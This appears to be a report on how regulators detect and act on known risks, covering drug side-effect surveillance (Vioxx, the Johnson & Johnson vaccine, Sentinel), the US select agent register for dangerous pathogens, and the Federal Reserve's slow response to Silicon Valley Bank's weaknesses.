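Multiplying every count by about 17 wouldn't correct for this, because the share of side effects that doctors report varies too much. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin peel off. Only 4% of 674 episodes over six years had reached the national monitoring programme, but staff at one Australian centre had reported about 72% of 81 severe skin reactions. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that some doctors forget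 to report or don't know how to use the system.

Under-reporting delays the discovery of a side effect, but how much this matters depends on the illness. A few reports may be enough to identify a side effect if doctors would otherwise hardly ever see the illness, but even thousands may not be enough if it is common. The Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine is an example of the first situation, and the painkiller Vioxx is an example of the second.

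| | Vioxx | Johnson & Johnson vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| FDA allows its use | May 1999 | 27 February 2021 |
| First strong evidence of harm | March 2000, from a trial | March and early April 2021, from six reports |
| First major official step | April 2002: new information on the label | 13 April 2021: a national pause |
| What happened next | 30 September 2004: the manufacturer withdraws the drug | 23 April 2021: vaccination resumes with a warning |

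### Vioxx

Merck sold Vioxx as an arthritis treatment that was easier on the stomach than older painkillers. It tested this claim in a trial called VIGOR, which compared Vioxx with one of those painkillers, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients. Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems, but about 0.4% of the patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen.

The trial had no placebo group, so the results could mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck argued for the second explanation. The FDA's outside advisers discussed the results in February 2001, but the label did not describe them until April 2002, about two years after Merck first saw them. At the time, the FDA could not order a company to change a label, so it had to negotiate the wording with Merck.

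Another trial, which Merck was running to test whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon, settled the question. This time the comparison group took a placebo. Among roughly 2,600 patients, 46 of those on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of those on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide within days of learning this.

Spontaneous reports played only a small part. The FDA received reports of heart attacks in people taking Vioxx, but many of these patients were at an age when heart attacks are common anyway. In the second trial, there were about 1.5 events a year per 100 patients on Vioxx and 0.8 on placebo. A doctor with 100 patients on the drug would have seen, on average, less than one extra case a year, and would have had no reason to blame the drug.

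Medical records could have been used to identify the heart risk of Vioxx earlier. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues studied the records of about 1.4 million painkiller users in California. They found a higher risk of heart disease with Vioxx, especially at high doses, but published the full study only in early 2005, after the drug's withdrawal. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US. That range depends on assumptions about doses and patients, but even a much lower figure would mean the delay was very harmful.

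Merck and the FDA therefore had important evidence less than a year after approval. More side-effect reports would have done little to speed up the withdrawal. A prompt placebo-controlled trial of heart attack risk probably would have sped it up, but Merck had little commercial reason to run one on a drug that earned about $2.5 billion a year.

### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine

Reports on vaccines went to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA ran with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anyone who gave COVID-19 vaccines had to report serious illnesses that followed, which was a stricter rule than for ordinary drugs.

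By 12 April 2021, more than 6.8 million people in the US had received the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. The two agencies knew of six women who had afterwards developed an unusual combination of blood clots in the veins that drain the brain and a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. The women were between 18 and 48, and their symptoms had begun 6 to 13 days after vaccination.

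The next day the agencies recommended a pause. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) gave a practical reason for acting so quickly. Doctors normally treat clots with the drug heparin, which could be dangerous for these patients. Several of the first patients had received heparin, so warning doctors could help people who had already been vaccinated.

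ACIP's *Summary Report* (2021), the record of an emergency meeting of the CDC's vaccine advisers on 14 April, describes how the cases were reported. Some came through VAERS, and others went directly to the manufacturer, including a Nebraska case it learned of from the editors of a medical journal. The manufacturer received VAERS reports only once a week, with many details removed to protect patients' privacy, and had to file public records requests to learn more.

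A much earlier case had occurred in October 2020, when a healthy 25-year-old man in the company's main trial went to hospital with the same kind of clot and a low platelet count. But another participant, who had received a placebo, also had a clot in the brain, so the trial did not clearly implicate the vaccine. By April 2021, European doctors had described similar cases after the AstraZeneca vaccine and linked them to a particular antibody. The company tested the man's stored blood for the antibody that month, and the sample taken after vaccination was positive.

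The alert quickly brought in more reports. By 21 April, doctors at the two agencies had confirmed 15 cases, three of them fatal, among 7.98 million doses, according to *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021). Publicity had raised the count, as it does with other drugs, but specialists checked each case and knew how many doses people had received, so they could calculate a reporting rate. It was 7.0 cases per million doses for women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 for older women.

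The advisers could then compare this danger with that of COVID-19. For every million doses given to women aged 18 to 49, they expected seven cases of the clotting illness, but 297 fewer hospital admissions and six fewer deaths from COVID-19. For older women, they expected one case of the illness and 394 fewer deaths from COVID-19. On 23 April the committee voted 10–4 to resume vaccination for all adults, with a warning about the clots. The four opponents wanted stronger language about the risk to younger women.

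The agencies took much longer to reach a lasting decision. In May 2022, the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to adults who could not receive a different one or would otherwise refuse vaccination.

### Why the vaccine pause came faster

The biggest difference was how rare the illness was. Clots in the brain's veins are rare, and much rarer in combination with low platelets, so six cases shortly after vaccination were unlikely to be a coincidence. They stood out even in a busy reporting system. *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* covers 13,725 reports, 97% of which were not serious. Heart attacks are common, so six extra ones among Vioxx users would have gone unnoticed.

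Officials were also watching unusually closely. The CDC's advisers had a working group on COVID-19 vaccines that met every week and a separate group of safety experts, and they knew from the European cases what to look for. With most drugs, the first cases are more likely to reach a reviewer who has many other products to watch.

The federal government also had clear power to act. It was buying and distributing the vaccine, so a recommendation from two agencies could stop its use almost overnight. Two other vaccines were available, which made a pause less harmful. Vioxx patients had alternatives too, but the FDA would have needed a slow legal process to take the drug off the market over Merck's objections.

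The vaccine was therefore close to an ideal case for spontaneous reporting. This case is weak evidence of how quickly the system would detect a drug that makes a common illness somewhat more common.

### Searching health records instead

In 2007, after Vioxx, Congress gave the FDA the power to require companies to change labels and carry out safety studies. Congress also told the agency to build a system for active surveillance, which means searching health records for harm among people known to have taken a product. The resulting system, Sentinel, uses insurance claims and electronic health records.

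The insurers and health organisations that take part in Sentinel keep their own records. The FDA sends them all the same query, such as how many people started a drug last year and how many of them had a heart attack within six months. Each runs the query and sends back totals. Because Sentinel counts a drug's users as well as their illnesses, it can estimate the rate of an illness among them and compare it with the rate for a similar drug.

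After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, doctors sent in many reports of serious bleeding. The FDA used a pilot version of Sentinel to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, an older drug, and found no sign that bleeding was more common with dabigatran. The most likely explanation for the many reports was that doctors paid more attention to bleeding in patients on a new drug. This first analysis did not adjust for differences between the two groups of patients, but it was much better evidence than the number of reports.

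Sentinel's wider record is less impressive. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) examined 82 potential problems that the FDA had found through spontaneous reports in 2014 and 2015. The agency had resolved 76 of them by the end of 2021, but its public Sentinel assessments covered only four, and none of those assessments supported the action it took. Four cases are too few to judge Sentinel's accuracy, but the low number suggests that the FDA rarely used it, at least publicly, to check problems found through spontaneous reports.

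One reason may be that even a large set of records contains few cases of a very rare illness. The Johnson & Johnson vaccine led to about 1.9 reported clotting cases per million doses, so the records of 500,000 vaccinated people would be expected to contain about one case. VAERS, by contrast, covered the whole country. Active surveillance is better suited to a problem like Vioxx, where the illness is common and investigators need to measure how much more common the drug makes it. Someone still has to decide which drug and which illness to search for, and they often get the idea from a spontaneous report.

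### How often reports lead to action, and after how long

The FDA publishes a quarterly list of potential problems it has found in its side-effect database. The FDA's *Potential Signals of Serious Risks/New Safety Information* explains that a drug's appearance on the list does not mean the agency has found a causal link. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* counted 603 listings between 2008 and 2019. The FDA had resolved 413 of them by December 2021, and 78% of those led to action. Nearly all the actions included a change to the label.

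That is a high success rate, but it applies only to problems that FDA staff had already picked out from millions of reports. How often the agency was right is also uncertain. The study found relevant published research for 57 of the resolved problems from 2014 and 2015, but at least one publication supported the FDA's action in only 17 of those cases. The agency may have had good unpublished evidence, or acted on weak evidence. A warning on a label can be reasonable even if the evidence is weak, because it does much less harm than withdrawing a useful drug.

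Spontaneous reports also contributed to 52% of the FDA's safety-related drug label changes in 2010, counted by safety issue (Lester, Neyarapally and colleagues, 2013, *Evaluation of FDA safety-related drug label changes in 2010*). Companies started more of the changes than the FDA did. The median drug had been approved 11 years before the change, but this does not measure how slowly officials responded, since some of the problems may have come to light only recently.

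Three drugs in *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* give a better idea of where the time goes.

| Drug and side effect | On sale | First FDA advisory | Added to the label's warnings or precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telithromycin, severe liver injury | April 2004 | January 2006 | June 2006 |
| Varenicline, suicidal behaviour | March 2006 | November 2007 | January 2008 |
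| Exenatide, pancreatitis | April 2005 | October 2007 | January 2008 |

The FDA issued its first advisory 20 to 30 months after each drug went on sale, and the label change followed within five months of the advisory. For these drugs, most of the time between sale and label change passed before the FDA was concerned enough to say anything publicly.

Withdrawals are rarer and often take longer. Onakpoya and colleagues studied 462 drugs that regulators or companies had withdrawn because of side effects, nearly all of them between 1953 and 2013. In 71% of cases, the best evidence behind the decision was case reports. The median time from first report to first withdrawal was six years for all the drugs and three years for those launched after 1960. Only 43 of the drugs were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country, so patients elsewhere could often still get a drug that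 one regulator had judged too dangerous.

Reports of side effects appeared in the medical literature sooner after launch for newer drugs, but drugs whose side effects were reported quickly did not leave the market any sooner after the first report. Faster reporting still helped patients, because the wait for a decision started earlier.

Some delays are easy to defend, because a regulator who sees one case cannot know whether others will follow. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* gives the extreme example of phenobarbital, which Sweden withdrew 56 years after the first reported death, in 1985. Doctors in many countries still prescribe it for epilepsy, because the benefits outweigh the danger for some patients.

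### Faster publication in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the FDA began publishing drug side-effect reports daily instead of quarterly, according to HealthDay's *FDA now providing daily updates on adverse events* (2025). On 11 March 2026 it launched a single platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), to replace its databases for drugs, vaccines and other products. RAPS's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems* reported that the agency planned for AEMS to cover every product it regulates by the end of May.

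The FDA had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, which together cost about $37 million a year to run. It expects the new system, which combines these databases, to save about $120 million over five years, and hopes it will remove blind spots. The FDA is also adding AI tools to digitise reports and black out private details.

Daily publication mainly helps people outside the FDA, such as university researchers, who no longer have to wait up to three months to see new reports. FDA staff could already see them before publication. The change doesn't lead doctors to report more cases, and the reports still don't show how many people took a drug. Outsiders can calculate ratios from the reports sooner, but those ratios can still be misleading.

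The FDA still publishes its own list of potential problems every quarter. Its *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* for July to September 2025 gives the status of each review as of 18 December, 79 days after the quarter ended.

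## What does registering dangerous pathogens achieve?

US laboratories must register before they acquire any of the most dangerous pathogens, whereas doctors and drug companies report a side effect after a patient has fallen ill. The government lists the pathogens and toxins whose possession, use and transfer require registration. These "select agents" include the organisms that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox. Officials can see from the register who may hold each agent, and the law lets them inspect those laboratories and stop their work. But the register has been of little use for finding unregistered pathogens. In the best-known cases, the discovery came from a customer, a city inspector, a cleaner or someone clearing a storeroom.

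### How the rules came to cover possession

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacist groups, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a Maryland organisation that supplies microbes to scientists. He claimed to represent a laboratory. The supplier became suspicious and alerted the authorities, but owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors had to charge him with fraud over the order.

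Congress responded in 1996 with a law requiring laboratories that sent or received listed agents to register, which closed the route Harris had used. A laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped any did not have to register.

This gap mattered in the autumn of 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and senators. Five people died. Investigators soon identified the strain, but there was no national list of the laboratories that held it, so they had to compile one. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's own biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, a complete register would have included his laboratory among the places to investigate, but it would not have identified which of the scientists there to suspect.

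A 2002 law extended the registration requirement to possession of dangerous pathogens, and its rules took effect in February 2003. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) describes the resulting Federal Select Agent Program as a response to bioterrorism attacks in the 1990s and early 2000s. Each new law closed the gap exposed by the latest attack or scare but left other gaps open.

### What registration requires

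Two agencies run the programme together. The CDC oversees agents that threaten people, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, oversees those that threaten animals or crops. A laboratory registers as follows:

1. It submits a form that lists the agents it wants, the people who will have access to them, the work they will do and where they will do it.
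2. The FBI checks each of those people against official records. A serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use or being in the country illegally is enough for a refusal. Clearance lasts three years.
3. Inspectors visit to confirm what the form says. If the laboratory meets the rules, it receives a certificate and can acquire the agents.
4. It keeps its entry in a national database up to date, asks permission before each transfer and for certain experiments, and typically renews its registration every three years.
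5. It immediately reports any theft, loss or release. A release includes an accident that exposes a worker, even if nothing leaves the building.

Registration is a condition of lawful possession, which makes it much stronger than a duty to report. An investment adviser who fails to file Form PF can be fined, but the fund's trades are still legal, whereas a laboratory that keeps a select agent without registration or an exemption breaks the law by having it. Officials can also refuse an application, or suspend or revoke a registration, before any harm occurs. Harris could be prosecuted today for having the plague bacteria, whatever he had told the supplier.

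This control causes delays. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, officials approved seven new registrations that year, one of which dated from 2019 and four from 2023. The number of registered organisations has mostly fallen since 2015. Those that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, but it is hard to tell how many others gave up useful research because of the paperwork.

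### What the reports contain

The 2024 report is the newest on the list in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*, and came out in September 2025. It gives these figures:

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 230 |
| People with clearance at the end of the year | 8,902 |
| People refused | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |
| Reports of theft | 0 |
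| Reports of loss | 9 |
| Reports of release | 273 |

Eight of the nine reported losses resulted from poor record keeping, such as staff using up or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. In the ninth case, the laboratory found the missing material after reporting it. The programme still referred all nine to the FBI, which is probably sensible because a real theft might look like a clerical error at first.

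Unregistered laboratories sent in 190 of the 273 release reports. Many are hospital or public health laboratories that test samples from sick patients and animals. They may not know that a sample contains a select agent until several people have handled it without special protection. The law does not require them to register in advance, but once they identify a select agent, they must tell the programme and then either register or get rid of the sample. They must also report any release.

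After the 2024 releases, laboratories offered medical monitoring or treatment to 945 people, 876 of them at unregistered laboratories. Nobody fell ill. Officials heard about the 876 only because laboratories that don't have to register must still report accidents. The programme also received 1,484 reports of select agents that laboratories had identified in samples.

Incident reports used to be much rarer. In a report to Congress, HHS and USDA, the health and agriculture departments, counted 83 reports of theft, loss or release between February 2003 and the end of 2006, or about 21 a year. The 2024 total was 282. As with drug side effects, the count depends on how many people can recognise an incident and know that they should report it, so the increase does not show that laboratories have become 13 times as dangerous.

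The programme says that since 2003 no laboratory worker has died, and no member of the public has fallen ill, because of work with select agents in regulated laboratories. That is a good record, and a death would have been hard to hide. But such deaths would be rare even under weaker rules, so the record can't show how many the programme prevented. The official count also leaves out incidents that laboratories fail to notice. GAO pointed out in 2009 that parts of the system depend on laboratories monitoring themselves and reporting their own incidents.

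### How the biggest failures came to light

The table compares four cases from 2014 to 2026.

| Case | Who found it | How long it had gone on | Whether registration helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox vials in a government storage room, 2014 | Staff at the site | Decades | Only afterwards, by providing a secure place to take them |
| Live anthrax shipped from Dugway, an Army site in Utah, 2015 | A company that had received some | 12 years | Partly: officials knew the sender, but not from the register who had received it |
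| Laboratory in Reedley, California, 2022–23 | A city inspector | Unclear | No |
| House in Las Vegas, 2026 | A cleaner, who told the police | Unclear | No |

The smallpox vials turned up in July 2014 in a storage room of a Food and Drug Administration laboratory, on the campus of the National Institutes of Health near Washington. Smallpox is among the most tightly controlled agents on the list, but the laboratory had not registered the vials because it did not know it had them. Staff moved them to a registered laboratory on the same campus, and then to the CDC. The register was useful here because it already showed which laboratories could hold the vials safely.

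The CDC, which inspected other organisations' laboratories, had problems in its own that summer. On 11 July it announced that it had stopped shipping high-hazard biological materials after a series of safety lapses, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

The anthrax shipments exposed a different weakness. Staff at Dugway used radiation to kill anthrax bacteria and sent the samples to other laboratories, which used them to develop tests, but the treatment sometimes failed. Over 12 years, Dugway sent live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories around the world. GAO credits the Defense Department with the discovery, but a Maryland company raised the first alert in May 2015 after growing bacteria from its sample.

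Dugway was registered and open to inspection, but its shipments were not covered by the rules on transfers, which do not apply to dead bacteria. Dugway did not need permission to send them, and the recipients did not have to be registered, so officials had to rely on the Army's shipping records when they needed to warn those laboratories. Registration did at least mean that the programme already had authority over Dugway and knew whom to call there.

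Other laboratories, like Dugway, had failed to kill pathogens they believed were dead. The programme knew of 10 such incidents between 2003 and 2015. GAO found 11 more, and *High-Containment Laboratories*, another GAO report, concluded that the true number was unknown. One reason was that the reporting form did not distinguish this kind of accident from others, much as Form PF had combined different trades in one figure. Officials had received reports on some of the incidents without recognising what they had in common. A question asking laboratories to identify such accidents might have revealed the pattern years before the Maryland company called.

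In November 2016, the Department of Homeland Security discovered that a private laboratory had also been sending a toxic form of the poison ricin to one of the department's training centres by mistake since 2011. According to documents that GAO cites, the smallpox, anthrax and ricin incidents caused no infections, severe illness or deaths.

### Whether the programme could oversee its own parents

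In 2017 GAO assessed the programme against five elements of effective oversight: independence, the ability to carry out reviews, expertise, transparency and the authority to enforce the rules. Its most serious criticism concerned independence, because the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the programme and both have laboratories that it regulates. GAO also reported concerns that inspections might not concentrate on the riskiest work, because the programme had never formally assessed which work that was.

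The agencies have since carried out all 11 of GAO's recommendations. APHIS now leads inspections of the CDC's laboratories, and the CDC leads inspections of APHIS's. The programme also gives each laboratory a risk score, based partly on its size, its agents and its past violations, and uses the scores to decide where to send inspectors. GAO lists these changes as complete, but it is harder to establish whether they made accidents less likely.

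The scores illustrate what a register is for. Nobody could rank 230 laboratories by risk without knowing which agents they held and how they had behaved. But an inspector who works from the register will visit only the laboratories on it.

Progress was slower in some of the departments that own the laboratories. After the lapses of 2014 and 2015, the CDC, the Defense Department and the Army planned safety improvements, but GAO found in 2016 that their plans lacked deadlines for some of them.

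### Reedley and Las Vegas

Around the end of 2022, a city inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a supposedly empty warehouse. The warehouse contained an unlicensed laboratory with about 1,000 mice and hundreds of vials with labels such as HIV and COVID-19, according to Hindustan Times' *How a routine inspection uncovered a secret China-linked biolab* (2026). That article dates the discovery to 2023 and mentions a foul smell instead of a hose. The CDC later said that the building held at least 20 infectious agents and a freezer labelled "Ebola".

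Searching the register for the owner's name, Jia Bei Zhu, would have turned up nothing. Even a perfectly enforced register might not have included his laboratory, because most of the pathogens named in press reports, including HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and the virus that causes COVID-19, are not select agents. Ebola is a select agent, but the label on the freezer does not prove that the virus was inside.

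This helps to explain the awkward response. Reedley's city manager, Nicole Zieba, said that when local officials raised the alarm it felt as though federal agencies "didn't want anything to do with it". In May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu on 12 counts, including conspiracy, fraud and lying to the Food and Drug Administration, over the sale of more than a million false COVID-19 tests. None of the convictions concerned the pathogens, as Zieba complained in ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026). Prosecutors had to use the law on medical products, just as they had used the law on fraud against Harris.

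The case has moved slowly. In late October, a court set 16 November for a motion for a new trial and 14 December for sentencing, the radio station KMJ reported in *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026). State officials were still clearing the warehouse in November, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026).

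On 31 January 2026 police searched a Las Vegas house that Zhu owned and found refrigerators, laboratory equipment and containers of unidentified liquids in the locked garage. The sheriff said the items looked like those from Reedley, according to the conservative outlet Blaze Media's *Another secret Chinese biolab found on US soil?* (2026). Police sent samples to an FBI laboratory. Yated's *Secret Chinese Biolabs Inside U.S. Pose Growing Threat*, which quotes a police report, says a cleaner had alerted police after she and a handyman became seriously ill. Police also found four bottles of hydrochloric acid in an open box in the garage, so the illnesses do not prove that a pathogen was there.

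The authorities had known about Zhu for about three years by then. Searching property records for his other buildings might have led them to the house sooner, and would not have required a new register.

Since 2003, regulators have learned of at least 100 discoveries of select agents at facilities that were not registered to hold them. In January 2024 they proposed an explicit duty to report such discoveries. That would help with honest mistakes, like the smallpox vials, where the finder wants to do the right thing, but it would do little about someone like Zhu.

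### The weakness of a list

The programme covers only what is on its list, which had 66 entries in March 2017. A list lets a laboratory manager quickly check whether a pathogen is covered, and lets a prosecutor prove that it was, but it goes out of date. The law requires a review every two years, and APHIS's *Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service December 17, 2024* (2024) records changes from one review, which took effect in January 2025. Regulators can act between reviews, but they first have to recognise that a new pathogen is dangerous.

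Scientists can also alter a pathogen so that its name is a poor guide to its danger. A weakened strain may be safe enough to exempt, while a modified version of an unlisted virus may be worse than some listed ones. The programme deals with this partly case by case. Laboratories can ask it to exempt weakened strains, and in 2024 it refused to exempt a strain of African swine fever virus. It also requires approval for experiments that would make certain agents harder to treat, and the list includes some hybrid viruses that do not occur in nature. These additions cover only dangers that someone has already thought of. In finance, Archegos had to switch from shares to swaps to stay outside a disclosure rule, but a biologist could create something outside the list without meaning to avoid it.

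According to GAO, Britain and Canada regulate all potentially hazardous pathogens and focus more on preventing accidents than on stopping terrorists. This approach works better for new organisms, because nobody has to add them to a list first. It also brings many more laboratories under supervision, including some whose work is not very dangerous, so regulators must decide how strictly to treat each one. Proposed registers of AI models involve a similar choice between a clear threshold and a broad description of danger.

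A broader US rule would have covered the HIV and tuberculosis samples that the CDC reported at Reedley. Prosecutors could then have charged Zhu over the pathogens themselves, and federal agencies would have had less reason to treat the warehouse as outside their responsibility. The rule probably would not have exposed the laboratory earlier, because Zhu, who lied to the Food and Drug Administration about his tests, was unlikely to register the samples.

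## Why do authorities act late on risks they already know about?

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank for technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023 after its depositors tried to withdraw most of their money in two days. Its supervisors had known about several of its main weaknesses for more than a year. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had 15 full-time staff assigned to SVB, who met its managers regularly and read its internal reports, so a lag in filings does not explain why they acted late.

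### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as start-ups deposited the money they had raised from investors. It put much of this money into long-term mortgage bonds that were safe from default but would lose value if interest rates rose, as they did in 2022. The bonds it planned to hold to maturity had an average duration of 6.2 years, so each one-percentage-point rise in interest rates cut their market value by roughly 6%.

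Accounting rules let a bank ignore such losses in its reported capital unless it sells the bonds. SVB would have to sell if enough depositors withdrew their money, and they had good reason to do so at the first sign of trouble. US deposit insurance covers only $250,000 per customer at each bank. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of its April 2023 review of the failure, 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, compared with 41% at similar large banks.

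Fed supervisors tell a bank about problems through written findings, some of which require immediate attention. They also rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5. They can escalate serious problems to an enforcement action, which may be informal, such as a memorandum of understanding in which the bank commits to specific repairs. The timeline draws mainly on another chapter of the review, the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*.

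| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | SVB was breaching its own limit on long-term interest rate risk. | They issued no finding on it and rated this area satisfactory. |
| November 2021 | SVB's liquidity stress tests and emergency funding plans were inadequate. | They issued six findings but postponed the annual rating. |
| May 2022 | The board, risk management and internal audit were ineffective. | They issued three urgent findings. |
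| August 2022 | In SVB's own stress test, it would run about $18 billion short of cash within 30 days. | They cut its overall rating from 2 to 3 and planned a memorandum, but still called its liquidity sufficient. |
| November 2022 | SVB's model had predicted that income would rise with interest rates, and it fell. | They issued their first finding on interest rate risk and planned another downgrade. |
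| December 2022 | Clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year. SVB might have to sell bonds at a loss. | They sent a memo to senior officials. |
| 14 February 2023 | Banks with large unrealised losses faced "significant safety and soundness risks". | Staff briefed the Fed's governors, using SVB as an example, and proposed training and outreach to banks. |

On 8 March SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, about 25% of all deposits, and SVB expected them to withdraw another 62% the day after, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison*. By comparison, one large bank in 2008 lost 4.4% of its deposits in 19 days. California's regulator closed SVB on the morning of 10 March, while the memorandum was still a draft.

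SVB had 31 open findings by then. Fed officials told GAO that this was about three times the average for large banks in its supervisory group (*Bank Supervision*, 2024). But 13 of the 31 concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity, and only one concerned interest rate risk. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that bank examination had come to resemble management consulting, and that examiners should pay more attention to core financial risks.

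Officials therefore acted late partly because they failed the third test, understanding. In August 2022 they agreed that SVB's weaknesses did not yet threaten its safety, because they saw poor risk management at a profitable bank and did not connect it with the danger of a run. Outsiders made similar mistakes, and 23 of the 24 stock analysts who covered SVB rated its shares "buy" or "hold" on 1 March 2023. But supervisors had found serious weaknesses 16 months before the bank failed, and misunderstanding alone doesn't explain why they pressed it so gently to fix them.

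### Most warnings are false alarms

Suppose a supervisor watches 1,000 firms, of which 10 will fail in the next year. Her warning signal flags 90% of the firms that will fail and 5% of those that won't.

1. The signal flags 9 of the 10 firms that will fail.
2. It also flags about 50 of the 990 that won't.
3. Only 9 of the 59 flagged firms, or about 15%, will fail.

If she forces all 59 to shrink, she will be wrong about 50 of them. The odds are usually worse for banks. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) uses data in which about 0.29% of banks failed within a year. At that rate, the same signal would give fewer than 3 true alarms for every 50 false ones.

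The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises some banks, keeps a list of problem banks. MUFG's *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that the list had 884 banks in 2010 and that about 90 banks failed in 2011. Even if all the failed banks were on the list, about nine in ten listed banks survived 2011. Some of the survivors failed later, though, and others may have survived because supervisors made them change. Silicon Valley Bank would not have qualified for the list, which requires a rating of 4 or 5.

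When many alarms are false, a supervisor can still act on them by starting with a step that puts little burden on sound firms. If she runs a second, equally accurate check on the 59 firms, about 8 true alarms and 2 or 3 false ones remain. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated errors, which is optimistic if both rely on the same accounts. At SVB, supervisors could have insisted on a test loan from the discount window, the Fed's emergency lending facility. SVB had never tried one and had pledged little collateral there. The test would have put almost no burden on a sound bank.

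Supervisors' warnings are also more accurate when failure is close. Given one bank that will fail within a year and one that won't, supervisory ratings identify the one that will fail about 96% of the time. For failures four to five years away, the figure is about 66%, compared with 78% for a model based on the banks' accounts. The risk of a false alarm is therefore a weaker excuse for inaction in a bank's final months than it is years earlier.

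### Early action is costly and earns little credit

If a supervisor makes a profitable bank hold more cash and the bank survives, its owners can point to the lost profits, but nobody can prove it would otherwise have failed. Staff who spoke to the Federal Reserve for its review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure repeatedly described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them. In late 2021 a new supervisory team considered downgrading the bank's governance rating. Officials decided the case was not strong enough, partly because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier. The downgrade came nine months later. *Key Takeaways*, the review's summary, calls the Fed's approach "too deliberative".

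Correia and colleagues measured the costs and benefits of being stricter. Before the financial crisis, state and federal examiners took turns at many banks, and the federal ones tended to be tougher. The rota largely determined which banks met federal examiners early in the crisis, so comparing the two groups comes close to an experiment. Stricter supervision had these effects:

- The chance that a bank failed rose by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.4%.
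- Failing banks closed about 430 days sooner.
- The cost to the deposit insurance fund fell by about 9% of the failed bank's assets, from an average of 22%.
- Growth in lending between 2008 and 2013 was 5.8 percentage points lower.

The estimates of speed and cost are based on only 116 failures, and the cost estimate is fairly uncertain. But the pattern fits the explanation well. Borrowers and bank employees notice closures and lost loans, while the savings from closing banks sooner go to an insurance fund that few people think about. Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, estimate that delays in closing 433 banks between 2007 and 2014 cost up to $18.5 billion, or 37% of the FDIC's estimated bill for those closures.

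Leniency towards troubled lenders can look like good policy at first. *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* compares US states during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and finds that more lenient states had more lending at first, then larger falls in credit and output.

Poor incentives cannot fully explain late action, because supervisors do close banks. Correia and colleagues find that modern closures almost never surprise supervisors and usually involve a decision by them. Officials are evidently willing to do something unpopular once a bank's accounts show that it is failing. Delay is also not always a mistake. In the theoretical model in *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution*, the best policy and the policy that minimises public losses cannot both involve fast intervention.

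It is also hard to tell how much the pressure on staff mattered at SVB. The Fed admits this in its review, which judged policies that earlier Fed leaders had introduced. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* criticizes the review for blaming a 2018 loosening of bank rules instead of inflation and the Fed's own interest rate rises.

### Responsibility is split

The San Francisco Fed, the supervision and legal staff of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, and California's regulator all had a say in SVB's memorandum. They also delayed it while they considered whether to include the results of upcoming examinations. In June 2022, analysts elsewhere in the Fed had listed SVB among the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to capital, and it was larger than every bank ranked above it. *Additional Topics*, another chapter of the Federal Reserve's review, concludes that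 it is unclear how such analysis affected supervision.

This problem has been worse at other authorities. The Office of Financial Research could not order any firm to change, and no UK agency was clearly responsible for acting on the Bank of England's 2018 review of pension funds' borrowing.

But the Fed was the main federal supervisor of both SVB and its parent company, and had ample authority to act. The failure of Signature Bank in New York, two days after SVB's, also suggests that a simpler structure would not have been enough. Signature's main federal supervisor was the FDIC, which had no regional reserve bank to coordinate with. In 2018 the FDIC told Signature to improve its liquidity stress tests and emergency funding plan. Those recommendations were still open when the bank failed, and the FDIC took enforcement action only the day before.

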